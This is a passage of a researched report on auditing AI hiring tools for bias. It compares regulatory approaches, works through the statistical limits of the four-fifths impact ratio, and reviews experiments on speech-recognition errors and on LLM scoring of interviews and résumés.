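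The ICO's detailed guidance on the new rules was still a draft in March, and on 13 November its advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) points out, so any provisions on bias testing will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

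### Ontario and South Korea

Ontario requires only disclosure. Since January 2026, its Employment Standards Act has required employers with 25 or more employees to state in a public job advertisement if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They don't have to name the tool or test it. Applicants therefore find out about the AI before they apply, which is earlier than under most American rules, but not how it affects people like them.

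South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI that makes or informs hiring decisions as "high-impact" if it significantly affects people's rights. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, keep documentation and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. The Act does not require an independent bias audit. According to the European Data Protection Board, Korea's data protection law also gives people the right to refuse an automated decision, or ask for an explanation of it, if it significantly affects their rights or obligations.

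### Self-assessment, regulator or hired auditor

| | EU vendor's self-assessment | UK regulator's audit | New York City's hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vendor | Regulator | Vendor or employer |
| What it covers | Data, design, accuracy, oversight and documentation | Data protection, including how the vendor tests for bias | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race |
| Who sees the findings | Authorities, on request | Vendor, with a summary for the public | Anyone |
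| After a bad result | Vendor decides whether its fix is sufficient, subject to enforcement | Vendor agrees changes with the regulator | Employer may keep using the tool |

Suppose a vendor's tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black candidates. In the EU, the vendor's own staff would have to look for the problem and decide whether they had done enough about it, knowing that a strict judgement could delay a sale. A British regulator could challenge their reasoning and wouldn't be paid by the vendor, but employers might never learn which product had the problem. In New York City, the employer would have to publish the 0.6 on its website, but only if it accepted that the law covered its tool and averaging in the auditor's data hadn't hidden the gap.

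The city's model also reaches more companies, at least on paper, because it applies to every covered employer. The ICO can audit only as many vendors as its staff have time for, and in 2023 and 2024 it audited only those that agreed. But it also checked how vendors obtained their ethnicity data and found that several were guessing. An auditor who only calculates ratios from a vendor's data could easily miss that.

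## What selection-rate arithmetic can and cannot detect

An auditor in New York City can do all the required arithmetic with a spreadsheet of outcomes, sexes and races. She doesn't need the interviews, the model, or any record of how well the people hired performed. This makes the impact ratio easy to calculate but limits what it can detect.

The agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 meant it to help their staff decide which employers to look at first, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. American courts have generally declined to treat it as the test for disparate impact, so a ratio below 0.8 doesn't always establish a case and a higher ratio doesn't always defeat one. Software developers often mistake the rule for the law itself, which Watkins and Chen (2022) criticise in *The four-fifths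 rule is not disparate impact*.

### Small samples

Suppose a tool advances 20 of 40 men and 8 of 20 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.80. That ratio is exact for those 60 people, but an employer also wants to know how the tool will treat future candidates, and they are a small sample for estimating that.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, because halving and doubling are then changes of equal size. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty, depends only on the four counts:

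√(1/20 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/20) = √0.1 = 0.316

The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.843 and 0.397, which convert back to ratios of 0.43 and 1.49. So the tool might advance women at anywhere from less than half to almost one and a half times the men's rate.

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. The usual version divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, assuming that both groups share one underlying rate (here 28/60, or 46.7%):

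z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/40 + 1/20)) = 0.73

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Here z is 0.73, so a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about 46% of the time. With the same two selection rates, the employer would need about 430 candidates for the gap to be significant.

The ratio and the test can disagree in both directions:

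| Candidates in each group | Rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| 50,000 and 50,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 3.2 |

The first two rows are Raghavan and Kim's example. In the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would turn adverse impact against women into adverse impact against men. The larger firm's gap is better evidence but still not statistically significant. The third row passes the four-fifths rule, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The last row's gap is statistically significant but so small that few people would care about it. For this reason, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), which had thousands of applicants, used the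 ratio instead of a significance test.

The 1978 Guidelines allowed for both problems. In the text that Watkins and Chen reprint, a gap smaller than the rule's limit can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. New York City's formula has no such test. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked the city to say how much data is enough (letter in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023), but the city left that to the auditor.

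The city's combined categories make the problem worse because they split the sample into as many as 14 groups and compare each with the group that has the highest rate. In the department's culture-fit example, three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. Had one of the three scored lower, their ratio would have been 0.67. The highest rate is also likely to be partly due to chance. If a tool tossed a fair coin for every candidate, with 12 candidates in each of the 14 groups, there would be a 95% chance that at least one group got eight or more heads. Any group with six, the average, would then have a ratio of 0.75 or less, even though the tool is unbiased.

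### The median and the real cut-off

For tools that give scores, the city's formula counts the people who score above the median. In a pool of 100 candidates from group A and 100 from group B, 52 from A and 48 from B might score above the median, so the published ratio would be 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92. If the employer has only 20 places for a second interview and gives them to the top scorers, 15 from A and 5 from B, the ratio at that cut-off is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

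Both figures are correct. The scoring rate shows only whether a candidate is in the top or bottom half of the list, not how near the top she is. The shop's recruiter opened only 40 of the 350 interviews, so the gap that mattered to applicants was in who reached the top 11%.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that comparing groups at the median can miss a gap even when two groups have the same average. If group A's scores cluster around 50 and group B's spread widely on either side, the ratio at the median is 1.00. But a low cut-off rejects mostly people from B, and a high one rejects more of A.

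They also tested the formula on 77,460 real candidates, whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten different models. The company passed everyone above 50. Comparing this cut-off with the median for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 cases. In four of them, a group fell below the four-fifths threshold at one cut-off but not at the other. In three of the four, the median missed a gap that appeared at the company's cut-off. One of these was a near tie (0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the company's cut-off), but the other two differences were substantial, with the ratios for candidates of two or more ethnicities falling from 0.85 to 0.75 and from 0.88 to 0.78. In the fourth case, the median flagged a gap for Asian candidates that was much smaller at the company's cut-off. The two cut-offs usually gave the same result, but a cut-off of 50 is a fairly easy test of the median, and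 a company that took only the top tenth could have found larger differences.

The authors work for Holistic AI, which had warned the city about the problem before the city adopted the formula. They propose averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. For Black candidates, one of the ten models reached 0.8 at only 33% of cut-offs. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the authors prefer to calculate the ratio at that cut-off. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias audit laws* that using the median everywhere does make audits easier to compare.

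Even at the real cut-off, the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the first employer hires five fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. An employer can also pass by setting a lenient cut-off at an early stage and later using the same ranking to choose whom to interview.

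### Pooling different jobs

A tool can favour one group for one job and another group for the next:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job Y | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 1.00 |

Federal guidance treats each job separately, but New York City lets auditors combine data from different jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that combining data can hide gaps between groups. For example, a disadvantage for group B in job X can be offset in the combined figures by an advantage in job Y, which doesn't help someone from group B who wants job X.

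Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose job X advances half of its applicants and job Y a tenth, with no difference between groups. If 80 people from group A apply for X and 20 for Y, while 20 from group B apply for X and 80 for Y, then 42 of A's 100 applicants advance and only 18 of B's. The pooled ratio is 0.43. An employer that sees this ratio might change a tool that was treating the groups equally.

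Splitting the data by job also leaves fewer candidates in each job, which widens the confidence intervals. An auditor who tests 100 jobs for significance at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms. She can correct for this with a stricter standard, as Bommasani and colleagues did, but she is then more likely to miss a real gap. Separate figures are clearly better for a vendor with thousands of applicants per job. The shop cannot split its data this way because all 350 applicants applied for the same job.

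An audit's result also depends on where and when its data was collected. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model can pass in New York and fail in Atlanta, or pass this year and fail in a few years, because the applicants differ. A vendor that chooses the data can also add well-qualified people from a group whose selection rate it is worried about, which raises that rate without changing the tool. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run audits at the company Eticas, suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York City, based on the population figures in them. They want the law to require local data from the last 12 months.

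### Candidates who don't state their race or sex

In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, 62% of applicants had not identified themselves as belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis. If the people who answer are typical of their group, leaving out the rest only makes the sample smaller, but otherwise the ratio of selection rates can be badly wrong.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and advances 500 from A and 350 from B, so the true ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.70. In group A, 40% of applicants state their race, whether or not they advance. In group B, 60% of those who advance state it, but only 30% of those who are rejected do, perhaps because the form comes late in the process. The auditor therefore sees 400 people from A, of whom 200 advanced, and 405 from B, of whom 210 advanced. B seems to do slightly better than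 A, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.96. Comparing the shares who answered would not reveal the problem, because they are almost identical, at 40% and 40.5%.

New York City requires the auditor to publish how many people are in the unknown category, but not what share of them advanced. In this example, 37% of them advanced, compared with 51% of those who stated their race. Publishing that rate would show that the people in the calculation were not typical, but it would not show which group was affected.

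Selection rates based only on scored candidates leave out people who give up before they get a score. If 100 men and 100 women start an AI interview, 90 men and 60 women finish, and half of the finishers in each group advance, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.00 among those who finished and 0.67 among those who started.

Guessing race or sex from names fills gaps in the data but adds errors. In the earlier example of two equal groups, a 20% error rate raised the ratio from 0.70 to 0.81. The distortion is greater when one group is much smaller. Suppose 50% of 900 majority applicants and 35% of 100 minority applicants advance, so the true ratio is again 0.70, and the software misclassifies 10% of each group. It labels 180 people as minority applicants, but 90 of them belong to the majority. Those 180 advance at a combined rate of 42.5%, against 49.8% for everyone else,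 so the ratio appears to be 0.85.

Errors may not be random, either. Software that guesses race from names is more likely to misclassify a Black candidate called Emily Clark than one with a distinctively Black name, and the two candidates may also differ in how they speak or where they went to school. The city's ban on inferred data in audits is sensible for this reason, even though it leaves more people in the unknown category.

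### Groups that nobody counts

A category can also be too broad to reveal that a group within it is at a disadvantage. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white candidates and 48 of 100 Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.96. Of the Asian candidates, 80 have an accent that the speech recognition handles well, and 44 of them advance (55%). The other 20 have an accent it handles badly, and only 4 of them advance (20%), so the ratio between the two accent groups is 0.36. No column in the city's table would show this, and employers don't normally record accents.

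Disability is even harder to check with selection rates. A single ratio for disabled people could hide low scores for people who stammer, because it would also include wheelchair users, whose interviews the software may score normally. Separate ratios for each disability would need more candidates than most employers have. Many people also don't want to tell an employer about a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned in its comment to the department. Age is easier to record, and there is some reason to check it. Hilliard and colleagues cite research in which older adults approached video interviews more formally than younger ones, and a tool that learned from younger people's answers might give formal answers lower scores.

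An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, even one on the city's list. If an applicant pool matched New York's population, 6 of the 14 combined groups would fall below that limit, according to the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite. Those six include men and women of two or more races, who number about 235,000 in the city. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption. But a ratio for a handful of people would be mostly noise, so an auditor should publish it with an uncertainty interval or combine several years of data.

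### Equal rates, unequal accuracy

A tool can select candidates from two groups at the same rate but identify capable candidates better than chance in only one of them. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates in each group would do the job well, and the tool advances 50 from each group. In group A, 45 of the 50 it advances are capable. In group B, it misinterprets so many answers that its choices are no better than chance, so only 25 of the 50 are capable. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the tool has rejected 25 capable people from group B and 5 from group A.

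Raghavan and Kim call this differential validity, a difference between groups in how accurate the predictions are. An auditor can't detect it from selection rates because she also needs to know who would have done well, and rejected candidates never get to do the job. She may have better evidence before launch, because a developer needs some measure of success to train a model, such as sales or how long people stayed, and can compare the model's accuracy for each group. HireVue already reports how closely its scores match experts' ratings on average, so an auditor could ask for the same figure for men, women and each racial group.

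A vendor could also reach a ratio of 1.00 by adding points to one group's scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans this in the United States, but Hilliard and colleagues point out that an audit of outcomes alone would be unlikely to detect such unequal treatment.

Unequal selection rates don't prove that a test is unfair. A hotel that needs Spanish-speaking receptionists might advance 60 of 100 Hispanic applicants and 15 of 100 others. The ratio of the two rates is 0.25, but the test may measure what the job requires. The low ratio is a reason to ask the hotel for evidence that it does.

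Replacing the impact ratio with a test of accuracy would be a mistake, though. If managers have underrated women for years, a model that copies their ratings will look accurate for both sexes. The impact ratio doesn't depend on those ratings, so it still shows the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Raghavan and Kim count this as one of its main strengths. An auditor also needs to test accuracy, because a model can select men and women at equal rates and still be useless.

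### Why keep such a crude measure?

*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), an analysis of the rule's arithmetic, finds the rule intuitive and direct but full of ambiguities. Being intuitive and direct matters in a law that thousands of employers have to follow. Anyone can check the division, and the result doesn't depend on a vendor's theory of what makes a good employee. The rule also works well when the gap is large and there are enough candidates. With 1,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 30%, the ratio is 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.67. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that gap, so the employer should have to give another one.

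A good result is much weaker evidence. A published impact ratio of 0.95 could come from a fair tool, from pooling jobs whose gaps run in opposite directions, or from measuring at the median score, which can miss a gap among the top scorers. Readers can estimate sampling error themselves, because the city requires each group's size and rate to be published, and a confidence interval can be calculated from those. But they can't separate the pooled jobs or find the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. An auditor with the original records can do both with little extra work, and she can publish the results because the city's rules set only a minimum.

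Measuring impact ratios can also improve tools, because models with similar accuracy can have very different ratios. Raghavan and Kim argue that scrutiny of the ratio leads developers to look for the less harmful models. But they also describe developers who remove data from a model and rebuild it until it passes the tests. A vendor that knows its auditor will use the median can close the gap between groups at that point without changing who gets the top 20 places.

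## Experiments on speech recognition and the scoring of interview answers

Selection rates can show that a tool advances fewer women than men, but not which part of the tool is responsible. A controlled experiment can identify that part, for example by having two people read the same sentence aloud or by giving a model the same transcript under two names. Researchers have often run such experiments on speech recognition and résumés, but much less often on job interviews.

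### Who gets misheard

The best-known study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), ran linguists' interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so the systems were failing on pronunciation rather than grammar. Black speakers in Rochester, who used fewer features of African American English, had error rates close to those of the white speakers, so transcript quality can differ greatly between two Black candidates.

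Later tests used other recordings, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives these figures for speakers from the Pacific Northwest (the Yakama are a Native American people):

| System | White | Black | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
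| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's system made fewer errors with every group than the other three systems made with white speakers, so error rates depend heavily on which system the vendor chooses. IBM's system had the same error rate for Black and white speakers but a much higher one for Mexican Americans. An auditor who compared only Black and white speakers would miss that difference.

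Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, or about 25 and 8 errors in a 300-word answer. A vendor using it could truthfully advertise an error rate below 10% for every ethnic group in the test. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a much smaller gap, with 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. A Black candidate would get a slightly more accurate transcript from Qwen but be further behind the white candidates she is competing with, and in a ranking that gap probably matters more than the small gain in accuracy.

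The same Whisper model did badly with Indian accents. Its error rate was 19%, compared with 17.6% for the much smaller Whisper-small, and half of its errors were words nobody had said. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and sometimes repeated a phrase over and over. Adding silence equal to a quarter of a clip's length quadrupled Whisper-small's error rate for African accents but barely changed its rate for Canadian accents. Candidates are more likely to pause than people reading a sentence aloud, because they often stop to think.

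For people who stammer, a speech recognition system's error rate depends on whether the transcript is supposed to include their repetitions. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 systems on interviews with people who stammer. Measured against what the speakers meant to say, without the repetitions, the best system had an error rate of 13.9% and the worst 72.8%. Measured against every sound they made, that best system's rate rose to 22%, and a different system had the lowest rate, at 17%. An employer should ask which kind of accuracy a vendor is quoting, because a system that writes "the th the th th therapy" includes the stammer in the text it sends to a scoring model, which may be rating clarity.

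Average error rates are even less informative for deaf speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke commands to Amazon's Alexa. It made no errors with ten of them and understood nothing from two, and its error rates for the other eight ranged from 0.6% to 31%. For D.K., the deaf applicant who complained about her HireVue interview, speech recognition could have worked perfectly, failed completely or fallen anywhere in between.

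Men may get worse transcripts than women. Koenecke and colleagues found error rates of 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women. *Fair or Fare?*, a test of automatic transcripts on seven social media and video-call platforms, also found lower accuracy for men, as well as for people whose first language isn't English.

### From a misheard answer to a lower score

One of the stammering speakers in Toyin and colleagues' data said "for uh as long as I was in the workforce". The system with the best score for intended speech transcribed this as "for long-standing the workforce". Suppose she is applying to the shop, and an LLM rates each of her five answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. The LLM receives only the text, so it can't detect the transcription error. If the error lowers that answer's rating from 3 to 2, and her other four answers get a 3, her average falls from 3.0 to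 2.8. If a third of applicants score below 2.9, she is now in the bottom tier. A recruiter who played the recording would probably notice the mistake, but may reject her without playing it.

People react similarly to bad transcripts. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed viewers a talk with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Viewers rated both the speaker and the content lower when the subtitles were faulty, whatever the speaker's accent, even though they could also watch the speaker.

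However, the most direct test on interviews, *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, found that biased transcription did not lead to biased scores. The study used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants. The researchers transcribed them by hand and with four speech-recognition services, then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial services were biased in nearly every comparison, but the models' scores didn't meaningfully widen the gaps between groups and matched the original ratings about equally well for each group.

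This is good evidence that speech recognition error rates don't prove discrimination in scoring. A few wrong words may not change the overall impression of an answer, and a model trained on faulty transcripts can learn to work around typical mistakes. An LLM that scores answers without such training lacks that advantage. The result also concerns group averages, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose speech the software transcribes very poorly. An auditor can test the effect of transcription errors directly by giving the tool a human transcript and a machine transcript of the same recording and comparing the scores.

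### Experiments on interview answers

Of these experiments, *Invisible Filters* comes closest to testing how LLMs score real interview speech. The researchers removed names and places from transcripts from 99 Indian and 95 mostly British job seekers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate them from 1 to 5. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and hedging, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling.

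These gaps are large, but it is unclear how much of them is bias. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and presumably had more work experience to tell stories about. Without ratings from human experts, nobody can rule out that the Indian answers were weaker on average. Transcription may also have contributed to the gaps, because longer sentences lowered the scores and the software partly determines where sentences end in a transcript.

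The hedging experiment in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* is cleaner because it changes only the wording of the answers. Across seven models, scores averaged 3.28 for confident answers and 2.61 for hedged ones, 20% lower. The 25.6% in the abstract seems to be the same gap as a share of the lower score. Praise for clarity appeared in Llama 70B's evaluations of 8 of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones.

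The effect on women as a group is probably much smaller than this suggests. The paper cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of about half a hedge in a 300-word answer. An individual who hedges constantly could lose far more points. In *Invisible Filters*, which used spontaneous speech, the amount of hedging had no significant effect on the scores.

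Models trained specifically to score interviews do better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports that no group scored more than 0.14 standard deviations below its comparison group, a gap the developers call minimal. Whether a gap of 0.14 has a minimal effect on who advances depends on the employer's cut-off. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve, an employer that advances the top 50% of the higher-scoring group would advance 44% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.89. An employer that advances only the top 10% would advance 7.8% of the other group, for a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

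LLMs also rate call-centre workers' recorded conversations with customers. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 real transcripts. Changing a detail of identity, context or style reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgements, depending on the model. A reversal rate doesn't show whether a group is worse off overall, because the reversals could help and harm it equally often. An LLM may also change its answer when the text is the same, so *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) first scores unaltered CVs several times and uses the variation in their scores as a baseline.

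### Voices and AI interviewers

Some AI interviewers may process the candidate's voice directly, so accent can affect more than the transcript. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 with spoken comprehension questions. The model answered 93.8% of questions correctly when the voice had a general American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent, so its error rate nearly doubled. An AI interviewer that misunderstands an answer may ask a worse follow-up question, which gives the candidate less chance to show what she knows.

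A model can respond differently to an accent even when it transcribes the words correctly. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), speech models gave less helpful answers to people with some accents, although two of the three models transcribed every accent about equally well. When asked to choose the speaker's accent from six options, the models were right 19% of the time, barely better than guessing. An auditor therefore can't rule out accent bias by checking a tool's transcripts or by asking the model to identify accents.

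Neither experiment scored job candidates. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) used a live AI interviewer, which asked four questions aloud and responded to the answers. It varied the race and sex of the interviewer's avatar to see how this affected participants' perceptions of the interview, so it gives no evidence on how an AI interviewer scores different groups.

### Résumé experiments and the change of direction

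Experiments with résumés are much larger, but they are only supporting evidence here because a résumé contains no speech. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and the model had to say whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. The results for five of the models were:

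| Model | Release | White callback rate minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in an earlier field experiment at large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that models of that period generally favoured white men. But results differed enough between models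 that nobody should assume which group a current model favours.

Again, a gap of 2.12 percentage points is more serious when the employer is more selective. The impact ratio is 0.96 if 50% of white applicants get a callback, but 0.79 if only 10% do.

The bias found can also depend on which decision is tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4. Taken together, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but five of the seven offered women lower pay on average. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

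The wording of the job advertisement can even change which group the models favour. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. When it used words such as "collaborative", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. When the advertisement stressed "cultural fit" instead of diversity, Black candidates' scores fell from 8.45 to 6.25 and white candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. The paper describes this as a penalty for non-white candidates, but Black candidates mainly lost a large advantage and ended up about level with white ones. The profiles stated each candidate's race or sex, which probably made the effects larger than they would have been with names alone.

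A vendor that switches to a newer model may therefore reverse the bias in its tool without knowing it. New York City accepts an audit for a year, and the audit can use data from before the switch. Pooling results from different models can also hide the bias. If GPT-3.5-turbo had screened half of a year's applicants and Llama-3.1-8B the other half, the combined gap would be about half a point, even though one half had a gap of two points and the other a gap of three in the opposite direction. An auditor needs separate results for each version of the model and a test that would detect a gap in either direction, since American discrimination law also protects white and male applicants.

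### What a name swap misses

A name swap tests whether a model reacts to the name itself. *Invisible Filters* applied this test to 50 of the Indian transcripts, giving each one eight different names that varied by sex, region and caste. GPT-4o's scores showed no reliable differences between the names. Yet the Indian transcripts as a whole had scored far below the British ones even with all names removed, a gap that an audit using only the name swap would have missed.

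In an interview, most of the information about a candidate's background is in how she speaks. Koenecke and colleagues give the example "he a pastor", which is ordinary grammar in African American English. This sentence was far less predictable to GPT-2, an early language model, than "he's a pastor". If a scoring model also favours the second form, it may give the first a lower score whether the candidate's name suggests she is Black or white.

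Testing for bias against a speech style or accent takes more work than changing a candidate's name. To test speech style, the auditor needs two versions of an answer that differ in style but have the same content, and it isn't always clear whether the content is the same. "I think the customer was satisfied" may be a habit of speech, or it may mean the candidate isn't sure. To test accents, the auditor can have several people read the same script, but they will sound less natural than real candidates. Synthetic voices keep the words and delivery the same, but may not capture how people with each accent talk.

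### From the laboratory to an employer's tool

Most of the LLM experiments used a general-purpose model with instructions that the researchers wrote. A commercial tool has its own instructions, rubric and speech recognition, and any of these can change the result. In Gerszberg and colleagues' tests, asking the models for a reason made them 15% to 26% less likely to hire a candidate. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which is set in Japan, cut résumés to 2,000 characters and ran each condition once, which an employer might not do. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* covered only software engineering interviews and used smaller models than many commercial products do. A vendor can reasonably object that none of these researchers tested its product. For the same reason, it can't cite the good result for GPT-5.4-mini as proof that an interview tool built on that model is fair.

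These experiments also can't show how many people a bias would affect at a particular company, because that depends partly on how recruiters use the scores. Suppose a tool takes half a point off the score of everyone who stammers. A recruiter who watches every interview can correct for much of that, but one who watches only the 40 highest-scoring interviews out of 350 may never see any of those candidates. The experiments also show only that a model rates two versions of an answer differently, not which rating better predicts how well the candidate would do the job.

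An employer can fill part of this gap by running the experiment on the tool it uses. The shop could ask people with different accents, and some people who stammer, to answer its question about the angry customer from the same notes. It could then put the recordings through the tool with the shop's own rubric and cut-off. Its 350 applicants will probably include too few people who stammer for a reliable impact ratio, but thirty recordings could reveal a large drop in scores before anyone who stammers applies.

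## Why tools built on language models are hard to audit

The shop's thirty recordings would show how its tool scored people on the day of the test. If the tool uses an LLM, the same recordings may get different scores on a second run, after the shop edits its rubric, or after the vendor switches to a newer model. HireVue's regression is easier to audit because its fixed weights give the same transcript the same score until someone retrains the model.

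### The same answer, scored twice

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it picks one. Suppose the probabilities for the transcript of one interview answer are 80% for a rating of 3 and 20% for a rating of 4. If the software picks at random in those proportions, two runs on the same transcript will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An auditor who scored 100 such transcripts once under a man's name and once under a woman's would find about 32 differences, even if the tool ignored names.

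Vendors can set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, to zero so that the software always picks the most likely option, though some variation remains. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used temperature zero with five models, but two of the services that ran them added randomness that the researchers couldn't control.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) measured this variation on interview answers. The researchers had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly rate ten sample answers from a popular online preparation guide, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". They used the lowest temperature available and collected 4,600 ratings. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs, ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to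 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. According to the paper's text, one model exceeded this threshold, but its table shows three that did.

A model's ratings can have low reliability even when most of them stay the same from run to run. GPT-5.4-mini had a reliability of only 0.34, although all its runs agreed for 60% to 80% of answers. It gave nearly every answer the same rating, so a little noise outweighed the differences between answers. Gemini 3 Flash had a reliability of 0.73, although all its runs agreed for only 20% of answers, because its ratings differed much more from one answer to another. An auditor therefore needs to report both how often a candidate's score changes and how often the order of candidates changes.

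The ratings also bunched together, with 77% across all the models at "Leaning Hire" and none at "No Hire". New York City's formula would work badly on these ratings because the median would be "Leaning Hire" and fewer than 9% would be above it. The formula would ignore the difference between "Leaning Hire" and "Leaning No Hire", although many employers would presumably start rejecting people at "Leaning No Hire".

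LLM scores can be steadier on other material. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model scored 11,020 pieces of fan feedback three times, and 81% got the same score every time. Almost all the others changed by one point. This consistency is good enough for measuring average satisfaction, but in hiring, one point can decide whether a candidate near the cut-off gets an interview with a person.

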